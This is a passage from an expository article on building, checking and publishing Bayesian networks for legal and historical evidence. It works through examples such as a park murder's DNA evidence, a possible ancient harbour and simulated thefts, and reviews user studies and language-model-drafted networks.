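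A network is ad hoc if its nodes, arrows or numbers are justified only by the answer they give. The next section covers the numbers. The nodes and arrows need independent justification because a mistake in them can distort the answer more than a poor estimate can.

### Hypotheses that exclude one another

In the network for the park murder, Mortera and Thompson use a single node for the killer's identity, with three values: the defendant, a Samoan man or someone else. Exactly one of these must be the killer. Three separate true-or-false nodes with the same priors (50%, 0.5% and 49.5%) and no arrows between them would imply a 25% chance that nobody killed the dealer and a 25% chance that more than one of the three did.

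The list should also be as complete as possible. Mortera and Thompson assume that the defendant either killed the dealer or saw someone else do it. But he might also have run away with blood on his clothes if he had come across the body a minute later. Their network omits this possibility, so its share of the probability goes to the other two.

Vague hypotheses make gaps harder to notice. "Someone else did it" covers a robber, a rival dealer and a stranger, who would leave different evidence. Jellema (2023), in *Reasonable Doubt, Robust Evidential Probability and the Unknown*, treats how detailed the hypotheses are as evidence about whether investigators have missed something relevant. This fits the harbour example, where the historian could think of carted sand only by asking what "no harbour" might mean for that field.

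### Findings and reports

A report can be wrong, so it needs a node separate from the finding it describes. The finding needs a node too, because drawing arrows straight from the theory to the reports overstates the evidence when several reports describe the same finding. Suppose the theory is that a site was once a harbour, and two independent excavators report the same layer of shells. Each report alone has a likelihood ratio of about 9. With arrows only from the harbour to the two reports, the ratios multiply to about 82, which raises the probability of a harbour from 10% to 90%. With a node for the shells in between, the combined ratio is about 17 and the probability is 66%, since the reports cannot count for more than the shells themselves.

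Bovens and Hartmann set a good example by listing the independence assumptions behind their network for a fallible instrument:

- Whether the instrument is reliable is independent of whether the theory is true.
- Given the theory's truth or falsity, whether the finding is real is independent of the instrument's reliability.
- Given the finding and the instrument's reliability, the report is independent of the theory.

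They defend the first only for cases where the reasons for trusting the instrument are unrelated to the theory, and they later drop it. They consider the other two "beyond reproach", but the third can fail when the instrument is a person. If an excavator is unsure about some white fragments and calls them shells because a colleague has just found an anchor, the report depends on the harbour through the anchor as well as through the shells. The fingerprint examiner who relied on the eyewitness also let other evidence influence the report.

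### Causes that the network leaves out

A network can safely leave out a cause that affects only one of its nodes, provided that the node's probabilities already allow for it. The historian therefore didn't need a node for carted sand until she had shells from two fields on the same farm. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins require any causal graph to include every common cause of any two of its variables, even if nobody has measured that cause.

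The DNA evidence in Mortera and Thompson's January 2025 preprint contains a common cause that is easy to miss. The unknown bloodstain in the park had a profile of six markers, places where people's DNA differs. The preprint lists how strongly each marker favours a Samoan source over a Hispanic, white or African American one.

| Marker | Likelihood ratio for a Samoan source |
|---|---|
| D2 | 1.34 |
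| CSF | 1.96 |
| D7 | 0.43 |
| D21 | 7.49 |
| D8 | 1.15 |
| D16 | 19.92 |
| All six, treated as independent | 163 |
| All six, from the network | 302 |

The ratios can't simply be multiplied, because the markers aren't independent given that the source was not Samoan. "Not Samoan" covers three populations in which the variants have different frequencies, so one marker is evidence about which population the source came from, and therefore about the next marker. Mortera and Thompson add a node for the population, which is the same for all six markers.

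Ignoring the population can make the evidence look too weak or too strong, as an invented case with two markers shows. Suppose 30% of Samoans have the observed type at each marker, independently. Everyone else belongs to group A or group B, which are equally large. At the first marker, 10% of A and 1% of B have the observed type. At the second, 1% of A and 10% of B have it. The average across the two groups is 5.5% at each marker, so multiplying the markers' ratios gives (0.3/0.055)², or about 30. But within either group, only 0.1% of people have both types, so the true ratio is 0.09/0.001 = 90. If instead 10% of A and 1% of B had the observed type at each marker, multiplying would still give about 30, but the true ratio would be about 18.

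The preprint's figures need some caution, because the six ratios in its table multiply to just over 190, not 163. The ratio for D7 also counts against a Samoan source, although the preprint gives the variant a frequency of 22% among Samoans and at most 16% in the other groups. The argument for the population node does not depend on these figures, but the size of the error does. In the simplified calculation for the murder case, a ratio of 302 gives the defendant who did not know the DNA result a 38% probability of guilt, while a ratio of 163 gives 54%.

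Information can be a common cause too, as when a defendant has read the DNA report before telling his story. It can also make an innocent suspect look guilty, if he reveals a detail of the crime that only the culprit should know but that he learned from another source. Jellema (2024), in *Perpetrator knowledge*, classifies arguments from 438 Dutch criminal cases about suspects' knowledge of such details and models them with Bayesian networks.

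Suppose 90% of guilty suspects who confess name the right weapon, while 2% of innocent suspects who confess under pressure guess it. Naming the weapon then has a likelihood ratio of 45 in favor of guilt. That ratio changes if the network includes a node for whether the police let the weapon slip during questioning. If they do so in 20% of interviews, and 80% of the innocent suspects who hear it repeat it when they confess, the ratio drops to about 5. A recording of the interview would show whether the police let the weapon slip.

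### A reason for every arrow

Each arrow into a node adds probabilities to that node's table. In Mortera and Thompson's network, the defendant's claim that the killer was Samoan has three parents, so they had to choose 12 probabilities for it. A modeller who adds arrows freely can nearly always find a combination of numbers that gives the desired answer. Each arrow should therefore come with a reason that someone could dispute. Mortera and Thompson draw an arrow from the DNA result to the claim because a defendant who learned the result might change his story to fit it.

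A missing arrow also needs a reason, because it asserts an independence. In the same network, no arrow runs from the killer's identity to the resident's statement that nobody else was seen near the park. If the defendant is innocent, the network gives that statement a 10% chance, whoever the killer was. But the defendant described a huge man, who would be easier to notice. Suppose the resident would have missed him only 5% of the time. In the simplified calculation, with a 0.3% chance of a Samoan type of profile if the killer was not Samoan, the probability of guilt for the defendant who spoke without knowing the result would rise from 36% to 53%. Mortera and Thompson might defend leaving out the arrow on the grounds that the park was dark and the resident was far away.

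### What an arrow means

People draw arrows for at least three reasons: one thing causes another, one claim explains another, or one claim can be inferred from another. Grim and colleagues' network for the failure of a canal levee in New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina has arrows from causes to effects. In their network for the theory behind COVID-19, an arrow from x to y means that y's credibility depends on x's, and often that x explains y.

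The calculation is the same under all three readings, and it can be the same even if the arrow is reversed. In the harbour network, one could draw the arrow from F to T, give shells a prior of 0.135, and give the harbour a probability of 0.667 with shells and 0.0116 without.

| | Arrow from T to F | Arrow from F to T |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour and shells | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.135 × 0.667 = 0.09 |
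| Harbour, no shells | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.865 × 0.0116 = 0.01 |
| Shells, no harbour | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.135 × 0.333 = 0.045 |
| Neither | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 | 0.865 × 0.9884 = 0.855 |

Since the two networks agree on every combination, no survey of sites could tell them apart, however large. In general, two networks imply the same independences if they join the same pairs of nodes and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose parents are not joined to each other.

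Adding a node can make an arrow's direction matter. When the network includes the carted sand, arrows run from both the harbour and the sand to the shells. If we reverse only the arrow between harbour and shells, we get a chain from sand to shells to harbour. The chain implies that once we know about the shells, the sand is irrelevant to the harbour. That is false, because the ledger recording the sand lowered the probability of a harbour from 67% to 11%. The reversed network needs an extra arrow from sand to harbour to correct this. It then takes seven numbers instead of six, and the diagram no longer shows that the harbour and the sand were independent to begin with.

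The statistician Philip Dawid (2024) writes in *What Is a Causal Graph?* that the arrows in a purely probabilistic network have "no intrinsic meaning" and are used only to work out which variables are independent. He compares them to contour lines, which help people read a map but do not exist on the ground. It is a mistake to treat an arrow as a cause merely because the network fits the data.

Giving arrows a causal meaning requires considering what would happen if somebody intervened. Suppose a prankster buries a layer of shells in the historian's field. This cannot change whether there was a harbour. Pearl represents an intervention by deleting every arrow into the node being set. If the arrow runs from T to F, deleting it correctly leaves the probability of a harbour at 10%. If it runs from F to T, no arrow enters F, so nothing is deleted and the prank wrongly raises the probability to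 67%. Philip Dawid prefers to keep the arrows and add a node for the intervention, so that the graph shows the assumptions about its effects. Both methods explain why experiments can settle the direction of an arrow when observation alone is not enough.

### The order of explanation

In *The structure of epistemic probabilities*, Climenhaga (2019) proposes as a general rule that an arrow should run from one claim to another if the first comes directly before the second in the order of explanation, usually because the first is a cause of the second. The basic probabilities are then those of each claim given its possible direct explanations, and all the others are calculated from them.

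Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between two urns and then draws a ball. Urn 1 holds one black ball and two white ones, and urn 2 holds two black and one white. Anyone who understands the setup can see at once that a ball from urn 1 has a 1/3 chance of being black. The probability that a black ball came from urn 1 is also 1/3, but most people would need Bayes' theorem to find it. Climenhaga takes this difference as a sign that the first probability is more basic.

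A stronger argument for following the order of explanation is that it helps us decide which possibilities to treat as equally likely. Suppose an urn holds one black ball and one white ball, and someone will draw twice, setting the first ball aside. If the first ball is white, they will add a green ball before the second draw. The possible sequences are black then white, white then black, and white then green. Following the order of explanation, we give black and white 1/2 each on the first draw, then divide the probability of white equally between the two sequences that start with it. The three sequences then have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Giving each sequence 1/3 instead would imply that the first ball has only a 1/3 chance of being black, even though a plan to add a green ball later can't affect the first draw.

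Climenhaga's rule also implies that a theory rarely belongs at the top of a network. In the nineteenth century, evidence that the Earth was fairly young counted against Darwin's theory, because evolution would not have had enough time. So the age of the Earth needs a node with an arrow to the theory. Assigning Darwin's theory a prior by judging its simplicity leaves out this dependence on the Earth's age.

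Philip Dawid argues that to check whether an arrow in an informal causal graph is correct, we need to know what it stands for without referring to the graph, and that everyday causal concepts are "woolly and hard to pin down". Explanation seems no easier to pin down. For example, whether a village paid harbour dues because it was a port, or was a port because it paid harbour dues, depends on whether "port" is a physical or a legal description. Climenhaga leaves open whether there are kinds of explanatory order beyond the causal and the metaphysical.

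Sometimes people know the reverse probability better, here the probability that a site with shells was a harbour. If records show that 90 of 135 sites with shells were harbours, the historian could enter 2/3 directly, but this figure holds only where one site in ten was a harbour. In a district where half of them were, the same shells would make a harbour 95% probable, while the probabilities of finding shells at harbours and at other sites (0.9 and 0.05) need not change. This is a good practical reason to follow the order of explanation, even for someone who agrees with Jon Williamson, the philosopher whom Climenhaga criticises, that networks are mostly a convenient way to represent probabilities that come before the network.

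### Patterns for legal evidence

People who build large networks can reuse small patterns, which Neil, Fenton and Nielson (2000) call idioms in *Building large-scale Bayesian networks*. In the measurement idiom, arrows run from the true value and the accuracy of the measurement to the measured value, much as in Bovens and Hartmann's network. The definitional idiom joins a claim to the claims that define it, and would suit a legal definition of "port".

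*A General Structure for Legal Arguments About Evidence Using Bayesian Networks* (Fenton, Neil and Lagnado, 2012) adapts the approach to trials. Some of its patterns prevent mistakes discussed above.

| Pattern | Arrows | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of evidence | From the fact and the witness's accuracy to the testimony | Treating testimony as the fact itself |
| Motive and opportunity | From each of these to guilt | Treating a motive as an effect of the crime |
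| Dependent evidence | Between two pieces of evidence, or to both from a shared source | Counting the same information twice |
| Alibi | From guilt to the accuracy of the alibi witness | Trusting a friend as much as a stranger |

The alibi pattern is the least obvious. Suppose a shopkeeper who has never met the defendant would place an innocent defendant in the shop 50% of the time and a guilty one, by mistake, 2% of the time. The shopkeeper's statement then favours innocence by 25 to 1. A friend might provide an alibi for 60% of innocent defendants and 30% of guilty ones, so the friend's statement favours innocence by only 2 to 1. The friend's accuracy depends on guilt because only a guilty defendant needs a friend to lie.

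In *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case using Bayesian Networks* (2018), Fenton, Neil and colleagues applied idioms, which are standard patterns of nodes and arrows, to the case of the woman killed in the Dutch woods. Idioms make a network easier to check, because a reader who knows the alibi pattern will notice if its extra arrow is missing, but they do not determine which facts in a case matter.

In an object-oriented network, a node in the main diagram can contain a smaller network, which the modeller builds once and copies. Hepler, Philip Dawid and Leucari applied this method to legal evidence in 2007. In Mortera and Thompson's network, a single node for the DNA report contains a copy of the same small network for each of the six markers. This keeps the main diagram readable, but mistakes in the small network carry over to every copy, as do corrections.

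Charlotte Vlek and colleagues proposed in 2014 that modellers start from the stories the two sides tell. Each story gets a node with arrows to the events in it, and a constraint ensures that at most one story is true. Evidence for one event then raises the probability of the story and of its other events. This approach also gives networks some of the strengths that Allen and Pardo see in comparing whole explanations. The modeller still has to notice where the stories overlap. Phone records showing that the defendant in the park had arranged to buy drugs would fit his lawyer's story and the prosecution's story of a quarrel over drugs equally well.

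A single modeller may overlook something that a group would catch. *BARD* (2020) describes software for building networks as a group, based on the Delphi method. In this method, people first give their opinions separately, then revise them after seeing the others'. For judges, who may never build a network themselves, *Combatting Bayesian Criticism* (2026) offers a checklist based on Bayesian reasoning. Whether a network should cover an entire criminal case is still in dispute. Mackor (2025) examines the question through Dutch case law in *Bayesian Modelling of Criminal Cases as a Whole*.

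### When people draw different networks

Careful people may still disagree about the structure. In *Modelling competing legal arguments using Bayesian model comparison and averaging* (2019), Neil, Fenton and colleagues let each side keep its own network, then compare or average the results. Climenhaga also recommends averaging when nobody knows which order of explanation is correct. Each network's weight in the average is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gave to the evidence.

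Suppose the historian has found shells in two fields on the same farm. Her network has a node for carted sand, and a colleague's does not. They consider the two networks equally probable beforehand.

| | Network with sand | Network without sand |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of shells in both fields | 11.1% | 8.3% |
| Weight after the finds | 57% | 43% |
| Probability of a harbour | 73% | 97% |

The average probability of a harbour is 84%. The finds favour the network with the sand only slightly, so most of the disagreement remains. Finding out whether farmers on that coast ever carted sand would do more to resolve it than digging in a third field. Averaging is better than quietly choosing the network that gives the preferred answer. But it includes only the networks that someone has drawn, so it cannot account for a common cause that both the historian and her colleague have missed.

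## Choosing the numbers and testing the network

Even people who agree about the nodes and arrows can disagree about the numbers in the tables. The numbers come from measured frequencies, expert judgement or stipulation, where someone sets a value for the sake of the calculation. Mortera and Thompson use all three in their network for the park murder.

| Source | Example from the murder case | What could correct it |
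|---|---|---|
| Measured frequency | How common each DNA variant is among Samoans | A larger or better sample |
| Expert judgement | A 90% chance that a killer would have the victim's blood on his clothes | Records of similar stabbings |
| Stipulation | A 50% prior that the defendant was the killer | Only an argument that another value suits the purpose better |

A measured frequency is less reliable when the sample is small. Suppose the historian knows of 900 fields without a harbour, and 45 of them contain shells. She therefore sets the probability of shells without a harbour at 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3.8% to 6.6%, which puts the probability of a harbour between 60% and 72%. If she had found shells in one field out of 20, her estimate would still be 0.05, but the interval would be about 0.1% to 25%, and the probability of a harbour could be anywhere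 from 29% to 99%.

The frequency must also be the right one. Dutch courts found the suspect guilty in 90% of cases in 2021, but van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Methods for Setting a Prior Probability of Guilt*, point out that using this rate as a prior would conflict with the presumption of innocence. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of just over 2 would then raise the probability of guilt above 95%. This prior would also count evidence twice, because the conviction rate already reflects the strong evidence that prosecutors tend to have when they bring a case.

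Experts often prefer words to numbers. The *BARD* software for building networks in groups accepts either, using a scale that US intelligence analysts follow. On this scale, "almost no chance" covers any probability up to 5%. That range may be precise enough for a report, but in the harbour network the phrase covers every likelihood ratio from 18 upwards. In other methods, experts give a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess, which at least records how unsure they are.

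Software can also fill in a number without anyone noticing. If a user leaves entries blank, BARD divides the remaining probability equally among them. A historian who forgot to enter P(F | not-T) would get 0.5 instead of 0.05, and the shells would raise the probability of a harbour to only 17%.

### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis measures how much the answer depends on a doubtful number. It has five steps:

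1. Choose one entry and a range of values that informed people might defend.
2. Keep every other entry fixed and recalculate the posterior across the range.
3. Report the lowest and highest posteriors.
4. Find the value, if any, at which the verdict changes.
5. Repeat for the other entries.

In the network with one arrow from harbour to shells, the prior is 0.1 and P(F | T) is 0.9. The posterior is therefore

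0.09 / (0.09 + 0.9 × P(F | not-T))

| P(F \| not-T) | Probability of a harbour, given shells |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91% |
| 0.02 | 83% |
| 0.05 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 25% |

A harbour is more likely than not if the true value is below 0.1. If that is all the historian wants to know, she needs good grounds for thinking the value is below 0.1, but she doesn't need to settle whether it is 0.02 or 0.05. If she wants to be 95% sure before paying for an excavation, the value would have to be below about 0.005, and both estimates are too high.

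Doing the same for the other two entries shows where better information would help most.

| Entry | Range tried | Probability of a harbour | Verdict changes at |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(F \| not-T), usually 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.3 | 91% to 25% | 0.1 |
| P(F \| T), usually 0.9 | 0.5 to 1 | 53% to 69% | 0.45 |
| Prior, usually 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 49% to 82% | 0.053 |

She should spend her time finding out how often shells turn up in ordinary fields, because refining her estimate for harbours would barely change the answer. But this result depends on the ranges, so she should choose them before she sees how they affect the posterior.

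Changing one entry at a time can also make a conclusion look more secure than it is. A prior of 0.07, a P(F | T) of 0.8 or a P(F | not-T) of 0.08 would each leave the harbour more likely than not. Making all three changes together lowers its probability to 43%.

Some conclusions depend less than others on the exact probabilities chosen. Mortera and Thompson write that these usually make little difference to the issues they are exploring. In the simplified calculation for their case, the probability that a defendant who did not know the DNA result was guilty depended heavily on the chance that a liar would blame a Samoan. But as long as that chance is below about 67%, his story helps him more if he did not know the result than if he did. Their conclusion about the value of a prediction is therefore much safer than any particular probability of guilt.

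Varying the numbers in a network does not test whether its arrows are right. In a training problem for BARD, a swimmer called Sam gives two samples, and both test positive for a banned drug. About 1% of swimmers take such drugs, and the test detects 95% of users and wrongly flags 2% of other athletes. The two positive samples raise the probability that Sam cheated to 96%. That probability falls to 49% when we learn that Sam took a medicine that gives a clean athlete a 10% chance of testing positive.

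That figure treats the two samples as independent, so a clean athlete on the medicine has a 1% chance of two positive results. But if the medicine affects one sample, it will probably affect the other, since both came from Sam at the same time. If it always affects both or neither, the probability of cheating is about 9%. Varying the chance that the medicine affects a sample from 5% to 20%, while still treating the samples as independent, gives probabilities of cheating from 80% down to 20%, a range that does not include 9%.

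### Testing networks on simulated crimes

A network could pass a sensitivity analysis and still be wrong. To test whether its answers are right, we need to know the true probabilities, and for real crimes we almost never do. Van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues (2023) therefore wrote a computer program that simulates crimes, which they describe in *Using Agent-Based Simulations to Evaluate Bayesian Networks for Criminal Scenarios*.

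In the simulation, an old person carrying something valuable and a young person walk around the main square in Groningen. The young person considers the object's value and the owner's age when deciding whether to steal it. The owner may also drop it by accident. There are four pieces of evidence: a psychological report on the young person, whether a camera saw the two people together, whether a camera saw a theft, and whether the object is gone. After 10,000 runs, the researchers knew how often each combination of evidence went with a theft, an accident or neither.

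They compared four networks. They either drew the arrows by hand, using Vlek's method of building networks from stories, or had an algorithm learn them from the simulated data. For the probabilities, they used either the exact frequencies from the simulation or those frequencies rounded to the nearest of seven values: 0, 0.01, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.99 and 1. The rounding imitates an expert who cannot tell similar probabilities apart.

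The table gives the average distance between each network's probabilities for the three outcomes and the true frequencies. Moving five percentage points from one outcome to another produces a distance of about 0.07.

| Arrows | Probabilities | Distance, combinations of evidence that can occur | Distance, all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | Exact | 0.025 | 0.141 |
| By hand | Rounded | 0.074 | 0.046 |
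| By algorithm | Exact | 0.021 | 0.137 |
| By algorithm | Rounded | 0.026 | 0.140 |

The hand-drawn network with exact probabilities did almost as well as the learned ones on evidence that could occur. Rounding its probabilities made it less accurate on such evidence but better at identifying impossible combinations, such as a camera recording a theft when the owner still has the object. For example, rounding one entry from 0.0004 to 0 ruled out a combination that could never happen.

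Rounding can distort a result more than these averages suggest. In the harbour network, it would change the prior from 0.1 to 0.01, P(F | T) from 0.9 to 0.99 and P(F | not-T) from 0.05 to 0.01. The posterior would fall from 67% to 50%. If the historian kept her prior of 0.1 and rounded only the other two numbers, the posterior would rise to 92%.

This test is encouraging for Vlek's method of drawing arrows, but it made choosing the numbers easy. Even the rounded probabilities used whichever of the seven values was closest to the truth, whereas a real expert may choose the wrong one. The people drawing the network also knew every event that could happen in the simulation. In *Evaluating Methods for Scenario Reasoning using Bayesian Networks* (2026), van Leeuwen and colleagues tested four methods when the network left out some possible scenarios. Some of the methods then gave probabilities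 that differed from the true ones, but one that defines each scenario as a combination of events did well whether or not scenarios were left out.

### Testing the prior

The study of priors for guilt used a different simulation, in which 200 people move among eight shops and one person steals a wallet. The evidence is whether a suspect was caught in the act, was holding the wallet afterwards or appeared on camera at the scene. Van Leeuwen and colleagues simulated 1,000 thefts and calculated the probability of guilt for the thief, a randomly chosen innocent person and the innocent person closest to the crime. They treated a probability above 95% as a conviction.

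They compared three priors. The population prior was 1/200, since any of the 200 people might have done it. The legal prior was 1/100, a fixed value that courts could apply to every defendant. The opportunity prior was 1 divided by the number of people who could have reached the scene as easily as the suspect, judging by where the suspect was last seen.

| Prior | Thieves convicted | Innocent bystanders convicted |
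|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 489 of 1,000 | 2 of 1,000 |
| Legal | 13 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |

The population prior gave results similar to the legal prior. None of the three led to the conviction of a randomly chosen innocent person.

Under the legal prior, only thieves caught red-handed were convicted. Holding the wallet and appearing on camera have a combined likelihood ratio of about 230, which raises a prior of 1/100 to only 70% but would raise a prior of 1/10 to 96%. Verdicts could therefore differ greatly depending on the prior, even with likelihood ratios taken straight from the simulation.

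The opportunity prior has an advantage because it uses additional evidence about where the suspect was. It also requires the court to know exactly when and where the theft happened and how many people were nearby. The simulation supplied this information, but police often cannot.

### Whether networks improve people's reasoning

People may not be able to build or use a network, even an accurate one. In *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (2020), Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues tested this with 59 people who had no special training. 29 learned to use a version of BARD for individuals, and 30 received general advice on reasoning with probabilities. Everyone then wrote reports on three problems with several uncertain and connected pieces of evidence.

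The network users earned 48% of the available marks, compared with 32% for the others. On the questions that asked for a probability, they scored 48% and the others 20%. The network users had 3.5 hours of training and the others had 1.5, so the extra training may explain part of the difference.

Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, tested the full system on groups. They assigned 198 people to 25 teams that used BARD and 58 people to work alone with ordinary office software. The people working alone also learned pen-and-paper methods for calculating probabilities. Over five weeks, the teams earned 41% of the marks and the individuals 17%. Across the three problems, the difference in average scores ranged from 1.4 to 2.2 times the standard deviation of the individuals' scores, a very large effect.

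About half the participants in each condition dropped out before the end. A more serious limitation is that the trial compared teams using networks with individuals working without networks, so it cannot separate the benefit of networks from that of teamwork. The earlier trial suggests that networks help even without a team.

The teams' advantage also depended on the kind of problem. The second part of one problem was harder because people had to see that one cause explained away another, and the teams' lead grew from 4.3 marks to 7.0. Another problem added evidence that was not independent, and the lead did not grow. Korb and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from one example of each. One possible reason for the difference is that the software can work out explaining away by itself once the arrows are right, but someone has to notice a dependence before drawing an arrow for it.

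The problems in the team trial also stated the probabilities, so that answers could be marked against a correct one. The result is good evidence that networks help people combine numbers they have been given. Korb and colleagues leave it to further research whether people choose better numbers with BARD.

### The zero-sum fallacy

A network can keep people from dismissing evidence that fits two rival explanations equally well. In three experiments, Pilditch, Fenton and Lagnado found that people wrongly assume such evidence supports neither explanation (*The Zero-Sum Fallacy in Evidence Evaluation*, 2019). The researchers call this a zero-sum view because people think evidence for one explanation must count against the other.

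The assumption is correct only if exactly one of the two explanations is true. Suppose a harbour and carted sand are independent and each has a prior probability of 10%. The probability of finding shells is 90% if either or both are true and 1% if neither is. Finding shells then raises the probability of each explanation from 10% to about 50%. The shells don't favour either explanation over the other, but they are strong evidence for each because they make it very unlikely that neither is true.

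A network with a separate node for each cause gives this answer automatically. A modeller can still build in the fallacy by making "harbour" and "sand" the only two values of a single node, which would give the shells a likelihood ratio of 1. A single node is right for the killer's identity in the park murder, but wrong for causes that can occur together or both be absent.

Lagnado (2021), in *Competing Causes*, reports that legal experts, as well as lay people, make this mistake. It also seems hard to correct, having resisted intervention according to *Cross-Examining Our “Fixed Pie” Approach to Truth*, the Association for Psychological Science's account of the experiments. *Competing causal debates and the influence of source credibility on belief revision* describes a failed replication of the first experiment, but it had only 16 participants and could easily have missed a real effect.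 A second experiment, with 53 people, did find significant results.

The fallacy could also affect which evidence people look for. *Zero-sum reasoning in information selection*, by Pilditch, Liefgreen and Lagnado, extends the research to this question. A historian who thought that shells could not distinguish a harbour from carted sand might not dig for them, although finding none would make both explanations much less likely.

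### Networks drafted by language models

Language models can now draft both parts of a network. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) counts the changes needed to turn diagrams proposed by such models into the standard networks. Its method reproduced the small Asia network exactly, and its diagrams of another network, Cancer, needed an average of 0.6 changes. Its diagrams of Insurance, which has 52 arrows, needed an average of 35.6, which was still the best result among the methods that used only a language model. The model may have reproduced Asia partly from memory, because that network has appeared in textbooks for decades.

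*Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) takes the arrows of 80 published networks as given and uses language models to estimate the probabilities in the tables. Combining these estimates with data improved the networks' performance, even when data was plentiful. This suggests treating a language model's estimates like an additional expert's and checking them in the same way.

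### What to publish with a network

To check a network, readers must be able to recompute it, so they need every node with a definition of its values, every arrow and every entry in the tables. Mortera and Thompson link to their full tables. They also list the likelihood ratio for each of the six DNA markers, so a reader can notice that the ratios do not multiply to the figure they report.

It is better to share a network as a file that software can open than as a picture, because anyone can then change a probability and see the effect. *bnRep* (2024) describes a collection of such files for networks from academic papers, including *criminal2*, one of the hand-drawn networks for the simulated theft in Groningen.

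Readers also need the reasons for the numbers. *BARD* notes that no accepted standard exists for recording where the parts of a network came from and how reliable those sources are. Its software prompts users to explain their choices, partly so that others in the group can disagree. It would help if modellers said whether each number is a measurement, a judgement or a stipulation, and what range of values they consider reasonable for it.

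The third thing to disclose is what the modeller fixed before knowing the finding. A historian could save a dated copy of her network before she digs, along with the posterior she would accept if she found shells and the one she would accept if she did not. Afterwards, she can still correct mistakes, as long as she lists the changes. For the harbour, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Before the dig | After the dig | Reason |
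|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 of 1,000 similar sites were harbours |
| P(F \| T) | 0.9 | 0.9 | Judgement of two archaeologists, who gave a range of 0.7 to 0.95 |
| P(F \| not-T) | 0.01 | 0.05 | She learned after the dig that farmers in the region sometimes carted shelly sand |

The last row shows that she changed a number after finding the shells, and that this lowered the probability of a harbour from 91% to 67%. If she had changed it from 0.05 to 0.01 instead, a reader would want much better evidence for the new figure.
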